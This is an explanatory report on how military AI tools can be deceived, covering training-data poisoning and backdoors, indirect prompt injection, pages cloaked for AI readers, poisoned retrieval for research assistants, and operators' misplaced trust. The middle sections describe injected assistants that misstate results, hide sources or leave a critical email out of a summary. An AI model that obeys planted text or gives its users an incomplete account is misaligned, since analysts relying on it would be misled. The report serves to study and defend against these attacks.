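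These experiments differ from military practice. The researchers controlled all the poisoned data and inserted the patch digitally. A marking on a real launcher has to be visible from a moving drone, and RAND's printed patterns stopped working as the drone climbed. Developers may also retrain a military detector on new footage, and radar or heat data could contradict a misled camera. The text experiments are closer to real conditions, since American forces used a commercial language model in the Iran campaign and developers train such models largely on public text.

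### Whether it is easier to poison the data or alter the target

In a thesis, Strom compared how large a change poisoning and adversarial examples each require. In the thesis's scenario, an army trains a vehicle classifier on correctly labelled pictures from open sources. The attacker can either modify some of those pictures or change how the vehicles look on the battlefield.

The experiment used points on a plane rather than pictures. A program scattered the points in two clusters, and a simple classifier separated the clusters with a straight line. In each trial, Strom calculated how far a chosen point had to move to end up on the wrong side of the line, which represented an adversarial example. To represent poisoning, Strom left that point in place and calculated how far a single training point had to move to shift the line past the chosen point. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoned point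 had to move 164.9 times as far on average.

Much of the ratio of 165 probably reflects the choice to alter only one point, so it doesn't show that poisoning a detector is 165 times harder than painting a truck. The position of the line depends largely on the average of each cluster, and one point among 100 has to move 100 units to shift that average by one unit. An attacker who altered ten points could move each of them less.

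The poison was also easy to notice because it reduced the classifiers' accuracy to an average of 77.5 percent of what it had been. The same proportional loss would take the invented vehicle classifier from 97 to 75 percent accuracy, and the army would reject it. Strom tried to repeat the comparison with a support vector machine, another type of classifier, but the attack worked on only some of the targets and the result was inconclusive.

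Strom also found that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage to one who had the exact training set. This finding matters more to someone planning a real operation, because an enemy would normally keep its training set secret. However, Strom also reviews image studies from 2019 and 2020 in which poisoned data with correct labels worked on models that the attackers could not examine.

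### Poisoning as a covert weapon

Conti wants the United States to poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia before any war begins. The poisoning would be a covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. An enemy drone trained on corrupted pictures might then misidentify American vehicles. Conti adds that poisoning would make such errors more likely but wouldn't guarantee them. Conti also argues that poisoning takes far fewer resources than the enemy would need to look for it. Even the enemy's suspicion could help the United States, because commanders who distrusted their targeting software might go back to slower human methods.

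The biggest obstacle is getting access to the enemy's programme. Conti thinks the surest method is to recruit an engineer inside it, but concedes that this is also the most difficult and the riskiest. It is also expensive, even though the corrupted images themselves may be cheap to produce. Conti adds that China and Russia are developing ways to check their data and monitor their models.

Attackers also have to contend with delay. The legal scholar Samuel White notes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoning happens mainly in peacetime, long before anyone uses the system in combat. A backdoor lets the attacker choose when to display the trigger. But by then the enemy may have replaced or retrained the model, and the attacker can't easily check whether the backdoor still works without displaying the trigger and risking its discovery. False material that an AI assistant retrieves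 to answer a question can work much sooner, because nobody has to train a model on it first.

The attacker may also lose control of the poisoned data. White warns that military and civilian systems share and reuse data, so corrupted records can spread to infrastructure or humanitarian work and may be impossible to remove completely. If the attacker poisoned public pictures, its own developers might collect them too. Conti adds that if a weapon trained on poisoned data killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States. The law places some limits on such operations, though White finds those limits weakest before a war starts.

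Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco warn more broadly in *The Data Is the Target* that as AI analysis comes to depend on large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. In daily use, for example, Palantir's MetaConstellation draws on identification signals that ships also use to avoid one another. False signals meant to confuse a targeting tool could therefore endanger a ferry.

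Corrupting a source that operators and their AI tools share could also remove the disagreement between them that might alert the operator. Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI models both learn from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, so one false entry could mislead both. But anyone who notices a false entry in a public source can correct it, which is not true of a backdoor inside a model.

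In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen discuss poisoning China's AI data as a theoretical option, though they say they are not advocating it. They recall a Cold War precedent from the early 1980s, when the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software. They say this led to a major pipeline disaster, though others dispute that the software caused it. Someone who plants a few bad pictures in an enemy's dataset has to guess what the finished model will learn, while a saboteur who writes faulty code can test it before delivery.

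Conti, White, and Corn and Jensen do not name a confirmed case of one armed force poisoning another's model. Hershkovitz's first four cases are all civilian: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network of websites, and a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered the problem in its own systems. China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026) accuses Japanese groups of feeding false accounts of the Second World War to leading language models. The accusation comes from a rival's military press and concerns civilian models.

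The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attacker would keep a working backdoor secret, and the victim might never recognise it. For example, if a classifier mislabels 20 launchers in one night, the staff may well attribute the errors to the weather.

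## Reports, web pages and images that an AI assistant reads differently from an analyst

False material that an AI assistant finds while answering a question can take effect within minutes, unlike poisoned training data. Suppose an analyst asks a language-model assistant whether an enemy brigade has moved to a certain port. The assistant searches news sites, social media and stored reports, reads 40 documents, and returns half a page with six citations, of which the analyst opens two.

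An AI assistant's answer may be wrong because a document is false, which could mislead any reader, or because the assistant received something the analyst would not see on opening the same document.

### Where the assistant's input differs

A web page contains more text than a browser displays, such as descriptions of pictures for blind readers and notes for search engines. Depending on how the software prepares the page, an assistant may receive all of it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller collections for instructions aimed at AI models. They confirmed 15,387 cases, 87 percent of which were invisible to people viewing the pages.

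An assistant may also see a different image from the one an analyst sees, because many assistants shrink large pictures before the model processes them. Shrinking merges or discards most of the pixels. The smaller version normally looks like the original, but someone can design an image that looks different once shrunk. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, with images in which text appeared only after shrinking.

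Shrinking an image can also mislead an assistant when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose a satellite image is 10,000 pixels wide and each pixel covers half a metre. A truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide takes up 16 by 5 pixels. If the software reduces the image to 1,000 pixels across, the truck is less than two pixels long and half a pixel wide. The analyst can zoom in on the original and see the truck, but the assistant, working from the reduced image, has almost nothing to detect.

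Websites can also recognise software by the name it gives when requesting a page, and send it different content. Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) compared what popular sites sent to a browser with what they sent to an otherwise identical program that identified itself as ChatGPT's page reader. The program got the same page from 74 percent of sites, a refusal from 21 percent and an altered page from 5 percent.

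Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, since sites also altered pages for an unknown bot 2.9 percent of the time. Only four sites sent AI systems extra text that a browser didn't receive. One of them, a major news publisher, added a bank's advertising copy. Chen and colleagues also cite reports from 2026 of a defamatory biography and decoy pages that sites served only to AI systems.

An adversary who controls a site could use the same technique to give the assistant a false report and show a harmless page to the analyst who clicks on the citation. The analyst would then find nothing wrong when making the most natural check.

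Refusals are much more common than false pages, and they leave gaps in the assistant's evidence that it may not mention in its summary. But the 21 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers' program only imitated a commercial page reader. They also used the real reader, made by Anthropic, to request pages that websites had refused to give the imitation, and it received 77 percent of them.

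The most ordinary difference, which involves no trickery, is that the analyst never opens most of the sources. If one of the six cited documents is false and the analyst opens two at random, the analyst has a one in three chance of opening the false one. The 34 documents that the assistant read but did not cite may also have influenced the answer.

### Why a model may obey a document

A language model produces its answer from one long sequence of text that contains the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents. Developers can mark where each document begins and ends and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but this training only makes the model more likely to ignore them. An ordinary database, by contrast, can store a customer's name without running any part of it as a command, whatever the name contains.

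The assistant's task makes it harder to separate instructions it should follow from material it should only analyse. To summarise a captured order, an assistant has to understand it as an order without carrying it out. If the analyst then asks it to format the summary according to an attached manual, it should follow the manual's instructions. A blanket rule against following instructions in documents would make the assistant much less useful.

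Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in a document or web page that the assistant treats as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. When the assistant read the page a user had open, it could follow instructions hidden from the user. The researchers found that a manipulated assistant might misstate its search results, show only some of its sources, or run further searches for evidence supporting the planted claim. An analyst could then receive genuine citations that the assistant had selected to support an adversary's story.

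Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to influence colleagues who use AI for peer review. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 research papers whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, which human readers would not normally notice, asked AI tools to review the papers favourably. One professor defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. A reviewer who does that is in a similar position to an analyst using an AI assistant, because both are experts who give the tool a document and get back a judgment that the document's author may have written. The report did not measure how many reviews the instructions changed.

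### How often injected instructions work

Success rates depend heavily on who writes the instructions and what the assistant is doing.

| Test | Assistant's task | Writers of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarise a web page | People who put them on real websites | 0.6% for closed commercial models, 4.2% for small open ones |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Use tools, write code or operate a computer | 464 contestants | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
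| Nguyen and colleagues | Carry out long command-line tasks | Researchers | 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model |

The summarising test is closest to the analyst's situation. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models with 100 of the instructions they had found online. Closed commercial models rarely followed the instructions, and they flagged the injection in a quarter of the trials. Across all the models, the attacks worked 3.9 percent of the time when software had reduced the page to plain text, and about 1 percent of the time when the software kept the page's code. A model can use the code to tell that a passage is in a part of the page that people don't see, and plain text lacks that clue.

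Most of those instructions were crude. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that skilled people do better. Their paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describes a contest with about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its visible answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least, though both now have successors. In one scenario a user asked for urgent emails, and the manipulated assistant marked a critical message as read and left it out of its summary, an omission that an analyst would find very hard to notice.

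The contestants saw the conversation in advance, knew which action to aim for and could watch the result before trying again. A real attacker would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, with an average success rate of 19.6 percent. It tested agents that ran commands over many steps, and its 19 models included some as old as GPT-3.5. The results are more relevant to assistants that act on a computer than to ones that summarise reports.

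Even a low rate may be enough for an adversary who can plant many documents. If each one has a 0.5 percent chance of working and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is

**1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 = 0.63**

A model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore similar ones, so the attacker would do better with 200 different documents than with 200 copies of one.

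Hostile use on the open web still looks amateurish. When Google scanned public pages, it found mostly pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and requests from site owners about how to summarise their pages. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but few used the advanced techniques that researchers had published. Google does not expect a permanent fix, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), written by a member of its security team.

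### How a few documents can dominate an answer

A planted document can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up texts relevant to the question and passes both to the model. The software first converts every stored text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question in the same way and passes on only the closest texts, perhaps five out of millions.

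A false text therefore works only if the software selects it for the question and the model gives the false answer after reading it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. For each question, they added five false texts to a collection of 2,681,468, and they got the answer they wanted for 97 percent of the questions. They did so without reading the collection or querying the assistant, but they knew the questions in advance, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

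A planted text can also do harm by taking a place that would have gone to real evidence. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question. If such pages fill the five places, the assistant may accurately report that it found no sign of the brigade.

Newer tests cover stronger defences and assistants that search the web.

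| Test | Material searched | Planted material | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2,681,468 texts | 5 texts per question | 97% |
| *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* | 5,233,329 documents | 5 texts per question | 72.8% |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Web search results | As few as 13 words on one page | 38% to 51% of reports, when the search returned that page |
| Zhu and colleagues | Web search results | 1 document | 54.7% of reports |

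*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested a defence in which another model reorders the candidates before the assistant reads them. With 100 candidates, the attack still succeeded 72.8 percent of the time, although the assistant was a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded less often as the number of candidates rose.

*CamoDocs* (2026), which uses the same collection of documents, found that planting too many similar texts can backfire on the attacker, because they form a tight cluster that a filter can pick out. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that its attack generally worked less well in larger collections.

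*SilentRetrieval* is one of the few studies to have people judge the planted texts. Ten language researchers rated 600 documents and flagged 56.7 percent of the *PoisonedRAG* texts as suspicious, but only 14.7 percent of the newer planted texts. An analyst might therefore have caught many of the early fakes by opening them, although the raters were looking for suspicious documents, which an analyst in a hurry usually doesn't do.

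Deep-research assistants can be misled by a single false sentence, even though they run dozens of searches to write a long report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked such systems 176 questions and found that their searches kept returning the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a topic. In a simulation, the researchers added a sentence about an invented Mexican restaurant to the search excerpt for a Reddit thread, and the report recommended the restaurant. They did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web.

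Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and inserted them into the search results of two open-source systems, each running on three models. No report reached the false conclusion when the search results had no false document, but an average of 54.7 percent did when one was inserted. Documents that looked like scientific papers misled the systems more often than ones that looked like social media posts.

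Before the experiment, five AI models with web search checked every document and classified each as misleading. Three of those five also wrote reports in the experiment and adopted many of the same falsehoods. A model that can identify a false document when asked to check it may still accept it while writing a long report. Adoption was 85.5 percent when the documents arrived just before the final writing stage, compared with 40.5 percent when they were there from the start and later research could contradict them.

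### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is probably the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in a year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots more than human readers.

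The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 percent of their answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2 percent and gave no clear answer in the rest.

Later researchers found a much smaller effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In an informal check described in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories that NewsGuard had used.

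Both samples are small, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard based its questions on stories the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search may return mostly propaganda. If they are right, the lower figure is the better guide for questions about well-covered news.

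It is less reassuring for intelligence work, because analysts often ask about a small village or a troop movement from the night before, and an adversary may be the first to publish anything about either.

### What carries over to classified systems

All these measurements come from commercial assistants, open-source systems or small research models. Nobody has published a test of planted text against an assistant on a classified network, so the danger there is inferred from these other systems.

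Some of the attacks should be harder on a closed network. An assistant there does not request live pages, so an enemy's website cannot detect it and send it a special version. The attacker also can't edit a curated collection of reports as easily as a Reddit thread, or watch how the assistant responds and try again.

Intelligence agencies deliberately collect text that their enemies wrote. An enemy that suspects an agency is reading its radio messages, or expects the agency to search an abandoned headquarters, can write messages and papers to deceive the assistant as well as the analyst. Public material can reach the assistant too, since Maven's inputs include social media. Cutting the agency's network off from the internet may stop a manipulated assistant from sending secrets out, but not from omitting a report from a summary.

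### Evidence that misleads the analyst and the assistant alike

A fabricated satellite image can deceive people and machines even when both receive the same image. If a forger adds 12 tanks to a picture of an empty field, a detector that reports 12 tanks has counted correctly, and the analyst who checks the count will agree.

Forgers used to depend on existing pictures, which could expose the forgery. In November 2014 Russia's Channel One broadcast a supposed satellite image of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which had been shot down over Ukraine that July. Internet users soon traced parts of it to older images from online maps. In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, Meier (2025) points out that image generators remove the need to reuse old material and can produce very large numbers of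 pictures. In 2021 geographers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington generated satellite images that made a Tacoma neighbourhood look like Seattle or Beijing. Closer inspection by the analyst or the assistant may not expose a good forgery, but a picture from another satellite or a check on the ground could.

False reports become more convincing when other outlets repeat them, because they then seem to have several sources even if they started with one. Meier recounts a Soviet operation that planted a story in an Indian newspaper in 1983, claiming that the US Army had created AIDS in a laboratory. Newspapers in Africa and South America picked it up, two East German biologists supplied a sham study in 1986, and the American broadcaster CBS mentioned the story in 1987.

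An AI summary can, in seconds, make five articles from one source look like independent support for a claim. An analyst who reads the articles side by side may notice that they share a sentence or a misspelt name. A summary in the assistant's own words removes those signs and leaves only the claim and its five citations.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the brigade has moved to the port, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A report of the move is three times as likely to appear if the brigade has moved as if it has not. With n independent reports,

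**new odds = 0.25 × 3ⁿ**

Five independent reports raise the odds to about 61 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. If all five are copies of one report, they count as one, and the odds are 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43 percent. An analyst who mistakes the copies for independent reports becomes almost certain on evidence that should leave the question open.

The Pravda network shows how such copies can spread. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources and that its content had appeared in chatbot answers. The chatbots did not mention the network's links to Russia, even when their sources reported those links. Lawfare describes the same process in other Russian campaigns, where AI summaries reinforce a false story once enough fringe outlets have repeated it.

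Experiments give mixed evidence on whether extra copies sway the assistant itself. In the open-source systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, increasing the number of false documents from one to five raised adoption only from 54.7 to 58.3 percent. In Google's commercial Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as files and could also search the web, three documents doubled adoption from 27 to 54 percent, and further ones added little. These tests scored only the assistants' reports and did not measure whether five citations persuade an analyst more than one.

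## How attacks change an operator's trust in the tool

Decoys, poisoned data and planted reports can all make an AI tool give a wrong answer, but the answer does little for the deceiver until an operator acts on it. An attack that the operator notices may also help the deceiver later, if the operator then ignores the tool when it is right. Much of the deceiver's success therefore depends on whether the operator relies on the tool, and on trust, the attitude behind that reliance.

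### Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one

Military crews trusted automated systems too little or too much long before the current AI tools existed. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgment instead. The opposite happened with the Patriot air defence system in 2003, when two accidents killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

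Lauren Kahn, who worked on both papers, also wrote a chapter on such failures for *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025). The chapter divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of omission and commission. An operator makes an error of omission by doing nothing because the tool gave no alert, for example when a pattern has hidden a truck from a detector. An operator who fires at a decoy because the detector labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a tool's advice despite evidence that the tool performs better.

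Kahn's chapter traces automation bias to the individual's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and habits. The Patriot accidents show the organisation's influence, since the crews were following normal practice. Kahn and her coauthors make a similar point about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. They think early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and say its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, warning individual analysts about automation bias would have changed little.

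### Deceiving an enemy about its own tool

Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguishes what an enemy believes about its AI from the AI's actual condition. Trust in a sound tool and mistrust of a faulty one are justified. A deceiver tries to create a mismatch between belief and condition, either unjustified trust in a faulty tool or unjustified mistrust of a sound one.

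Thompson argues that an operator's trust in a tool may not match its quality, because people judge tools partly by things unrelated to quality. An operator has good reason to consider how well the tool performs, whether it suits the task and how much of its working is visible. A human-like voice or an attentive manner can also increase trust, even though a bad tool can have both.

It is hard to make operators mistrust a sound tool because they see it give correct results every day. Thompson imagines a deceiver using decoys that disappear after a satellite photographs them, and messages that place the real equipment elsewhere, until the enemy's staff doubt their image-recognition software. This mistrust would be partly justified, since the software would have mistaken a decoy for an aircraft. The deceiver would also have to maintain the doubt for as long as the operation depended on it.

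Unjustified trust is more dangerous for everyone, because the enemy goes on using a faulty tool. Thompson warns that the tool might lead the enemy to strike civilians, which could bring demands for retaliation and escalate the war. The enemy might also find and repair the fault, in which case the deceiver has helped build confidence in a tool that works. Thompson adds that an organisation may require its people to use a tool whether or not they trust it. Shaking an analyst's trust might then not change what the analyst does.

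The thesis reports no experiments of its own. Its argument is based on the assumption that outsiders can change how much an operator trusts a tool, and that the operator's reliance on it will change accordingly. Only studies of people using AI advice can show how far this is true.

### How often people give way to advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment with a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Russia, China, the United States and several US allies. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they had been right. Then they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which the aircraft's features were partly or entirely hidden.

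After most of these answers, the survey offered a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which it described as extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and they did so 23 percent of the time.

That figure understates how often they gave way. Because half of the recommendations were wrong at random, about half contradicted the participant's answer, however good the participant was. If people changed only the answers that a recommendation contradicted, they gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements:

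**0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46**

This is a rough estimate of d in the earlier formula for team error, the share of cases in which the operator defers.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to defer to it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but too little to see its limits. They combined measures of each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. They estimated that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top.

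The fall at the highest scores is less certain than the rise. The published coefficients give 16 percent only for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the curve gives about 19 percent. Few participants came near that score, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The result supports a modest rise among people with some background in AI but provides little evidence about experts.

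Participants could also have changed their answers for reasons other than automation bias. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Somebody who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and it is reasonable to follow an adviser that the organisers describe as extensively tested. In this experiment, that description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right.

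### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In their summary tables, 14 percent of cadets' answers and 23 percent of civilians' answers changed, but the main text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often.

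The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser than civilians did. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when not told this, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians and that their trust is better calibrated to the tool's reliability. They suggest that military education helps, but say they cannot prove it. Part of the difference may be that the cadets needed less advice, since they were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds and the civilians in 52 percent. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar.

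Relying more on a well-tested tool is sensible, but it would not protect the cadets from a backdoor, which ordinary tests can miss.

Cadets and civilians had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale up to 1, although they relied on the advice to different degrees. Asking operators whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to predict how they will use it.

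### Errors that people can recognise

The aircraft experiments varied the advice at random, without an attacker. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead attacked the AI to see which errors reduced people's trust in it the most. They paid 225 online workers $1.20 each to identify birds in photographs, choosing from nine species with help from an AI model that was normally right 96 percent of the time. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then made a final choice.

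The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model named the wrong species. They picked these five at random for some participants, and for others chose photographs that people were likely to feel confident about, based on how much 179 people in an earlier trial had agreed with one another. They also varied whether the model gave a random wrong answer or the one it ranked least plausible. Participants then saw ten more photographs without any attack, all of which the model identified correctly.

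Participants relied on the model less in those last ten tasks if its earlier errors had been on photographs that people find easy. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but small, with the choice of photographs accounting for about 2 percent of the variation between participants (η² = 0.021). The effect on the trust they reported was even smaller (η² = 0.015) and was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The implausibility of the wrong answers had no clear effect.

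Even the effect on reliance depends on how one measures it. The significant result comes from counting every final answer that matched the model's, including those where the participant had agreed with the model from the start. When Lu and colleagues looked only at cases where the participant had first disagreed, which is closer to the usual definition of reliance, they found no significant difference. They also attacked the model in all four groups, so the experiment cannot show how much the attacks reduced trust overall.

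The direction of the result is still plausible. A person who can recognize a gull notices when the model calls it a sparrow, and starts to doubt its other answers. If the photograph is blurred, the same person cannot tell that the model is wrong and keeps trusting it. An analyst can therefore lose trust in a tool over a harmless mistake they noticed, and keep trusting it after a harmful one they missed. The model made no errors in the last ten tasks, so every participant who disagreed with it on those tasks was wrong.

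### A model of how reliance falls and returns

Research on attacks against AI has mostly left the user out. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They filtered the papers by keywords and by how closely their abstracts matched preset descriptions before reading any, so they may have missed some. Even if they missed nine in every ten, such papers would make up only about 1 percent of the list.

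They also proposed a simple model of how an operator's reliance changes with experience. After each task, the operator gives the tool a score between 0 and 1, and the new level of reliance is a weighted average of the old level and that score:

**new reliance = 0.8 × old reliance + 0.2 × latest score**

The operator uses the tool's answer as long as reliance is at least 0.7, and otherwise decides alone.

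Suppose an operator's reliance is 0.85 and the tool fails completely, for a score of 0. Reliance falls below the threshold, and the operator stops using the tool's answers:

**0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68**

If the tool then gets a perfect score of 1, reliance returns:

**0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.744**

Fan and colleagues assumed the values 0.8 and 0.7 rather than measuring them in people. With a weight of 0.8 on the old value, the operator in the example would be at 0.44 after three failures in a row and would need three perfect scores to start relying on the tool again. With a weight of 0.2, reliance would drop almost to zero after three failures, but a single perfect score would bring it back to 0.80. The choice of weight determines whether distrust lasts for one task or several. In the mathematical part of their paper, Fan and colleagues assume a low weight and call it more realistic,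 yet their simulation uses 0.8. They tested other values for the threshold and for the accuracy of the person and the AI, but not for this weight.

In the simulation, an operator worked through ten tasks, and errors were most frequent when an attacker interfered with two of them. With more attacks, the damage levelled off or fell, because the simulated operator lost trust in the tool and stopped using it, so the later attacks had no effect.

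This result depends on whether the operator or the tool is more accurate. Fan and colleagues assumed that the person is right 90 percent of the time and the tool 80 percent, so an operator who stops relying on the tool makes fewer mistakes. But armed forces often buy a tool because it is better or faster than their staff. If the tool were right 95 percent of the time and the operator 80 percent, abandoning the tool would raise the error rate from 5 to 20 percent, and the attacker would still benefit. Fan and colleagues also found that less accurate people made the whole system more vulnerable.

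The model also has a sharp cutoff that real people probably lack. An operator with trust of 0.70 accepts every answer and one at 0.69 accepts none, whereas a real analyst might check one answer in three, or only the important ones. The model shows that distrust can limit an attack as well as result from one, but it can't predict how many errors a particular crew would tolerate.

If operators update their trust roughly in this way, Simpson was wrong to suggest that one successful deception might permanently damage an enemy's trust in its AI. In the model, reliance recovers as long as the operator keeps comparing the tool's answers with the truth. It might not recover if the operator switched the tool off, because the tool's score could no longer improve.

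### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An operator who doubts an answer may ask the tool to explain it. Language models can write a fluent explanation whether or not the answer is right. An enemy who controlled the explanation could try to use it to keep the operator trusting a wrong answer. To control it, the enemy might have to break into the software or plant an instruction in a document the tool reads. But if the tool has based its answer on a planted report, it may write a convincing explanation without any further help from the enemy.

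In *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan tested such explanations on 205 people recruited at an American university and through an online marketplace. Each participant saw 40 test questions from subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and an explanation of a few sentences. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers, with instructions to justify the answer in a particular style. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

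The researchers define the trust miscalibration gap as

**gap = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers**

Users who can tell good answers from bad ones should produce a large negative gap. A gap near zero means the explanations have left users unable to tell them apart, and a positive gap means users trust the wrong answers more.

In the main result, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of 0.06 that could easily be chance. But this covers only the roughly 65 percent of cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Participants who spotted an error would tend to say they had relied on their own knowledge, so the result leaves out many cases where the deception failed. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so people could tell them apart, though not well.

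The size of the gap varied greatly with the question and the person's reason for trusting the answer.

| Cases | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
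| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

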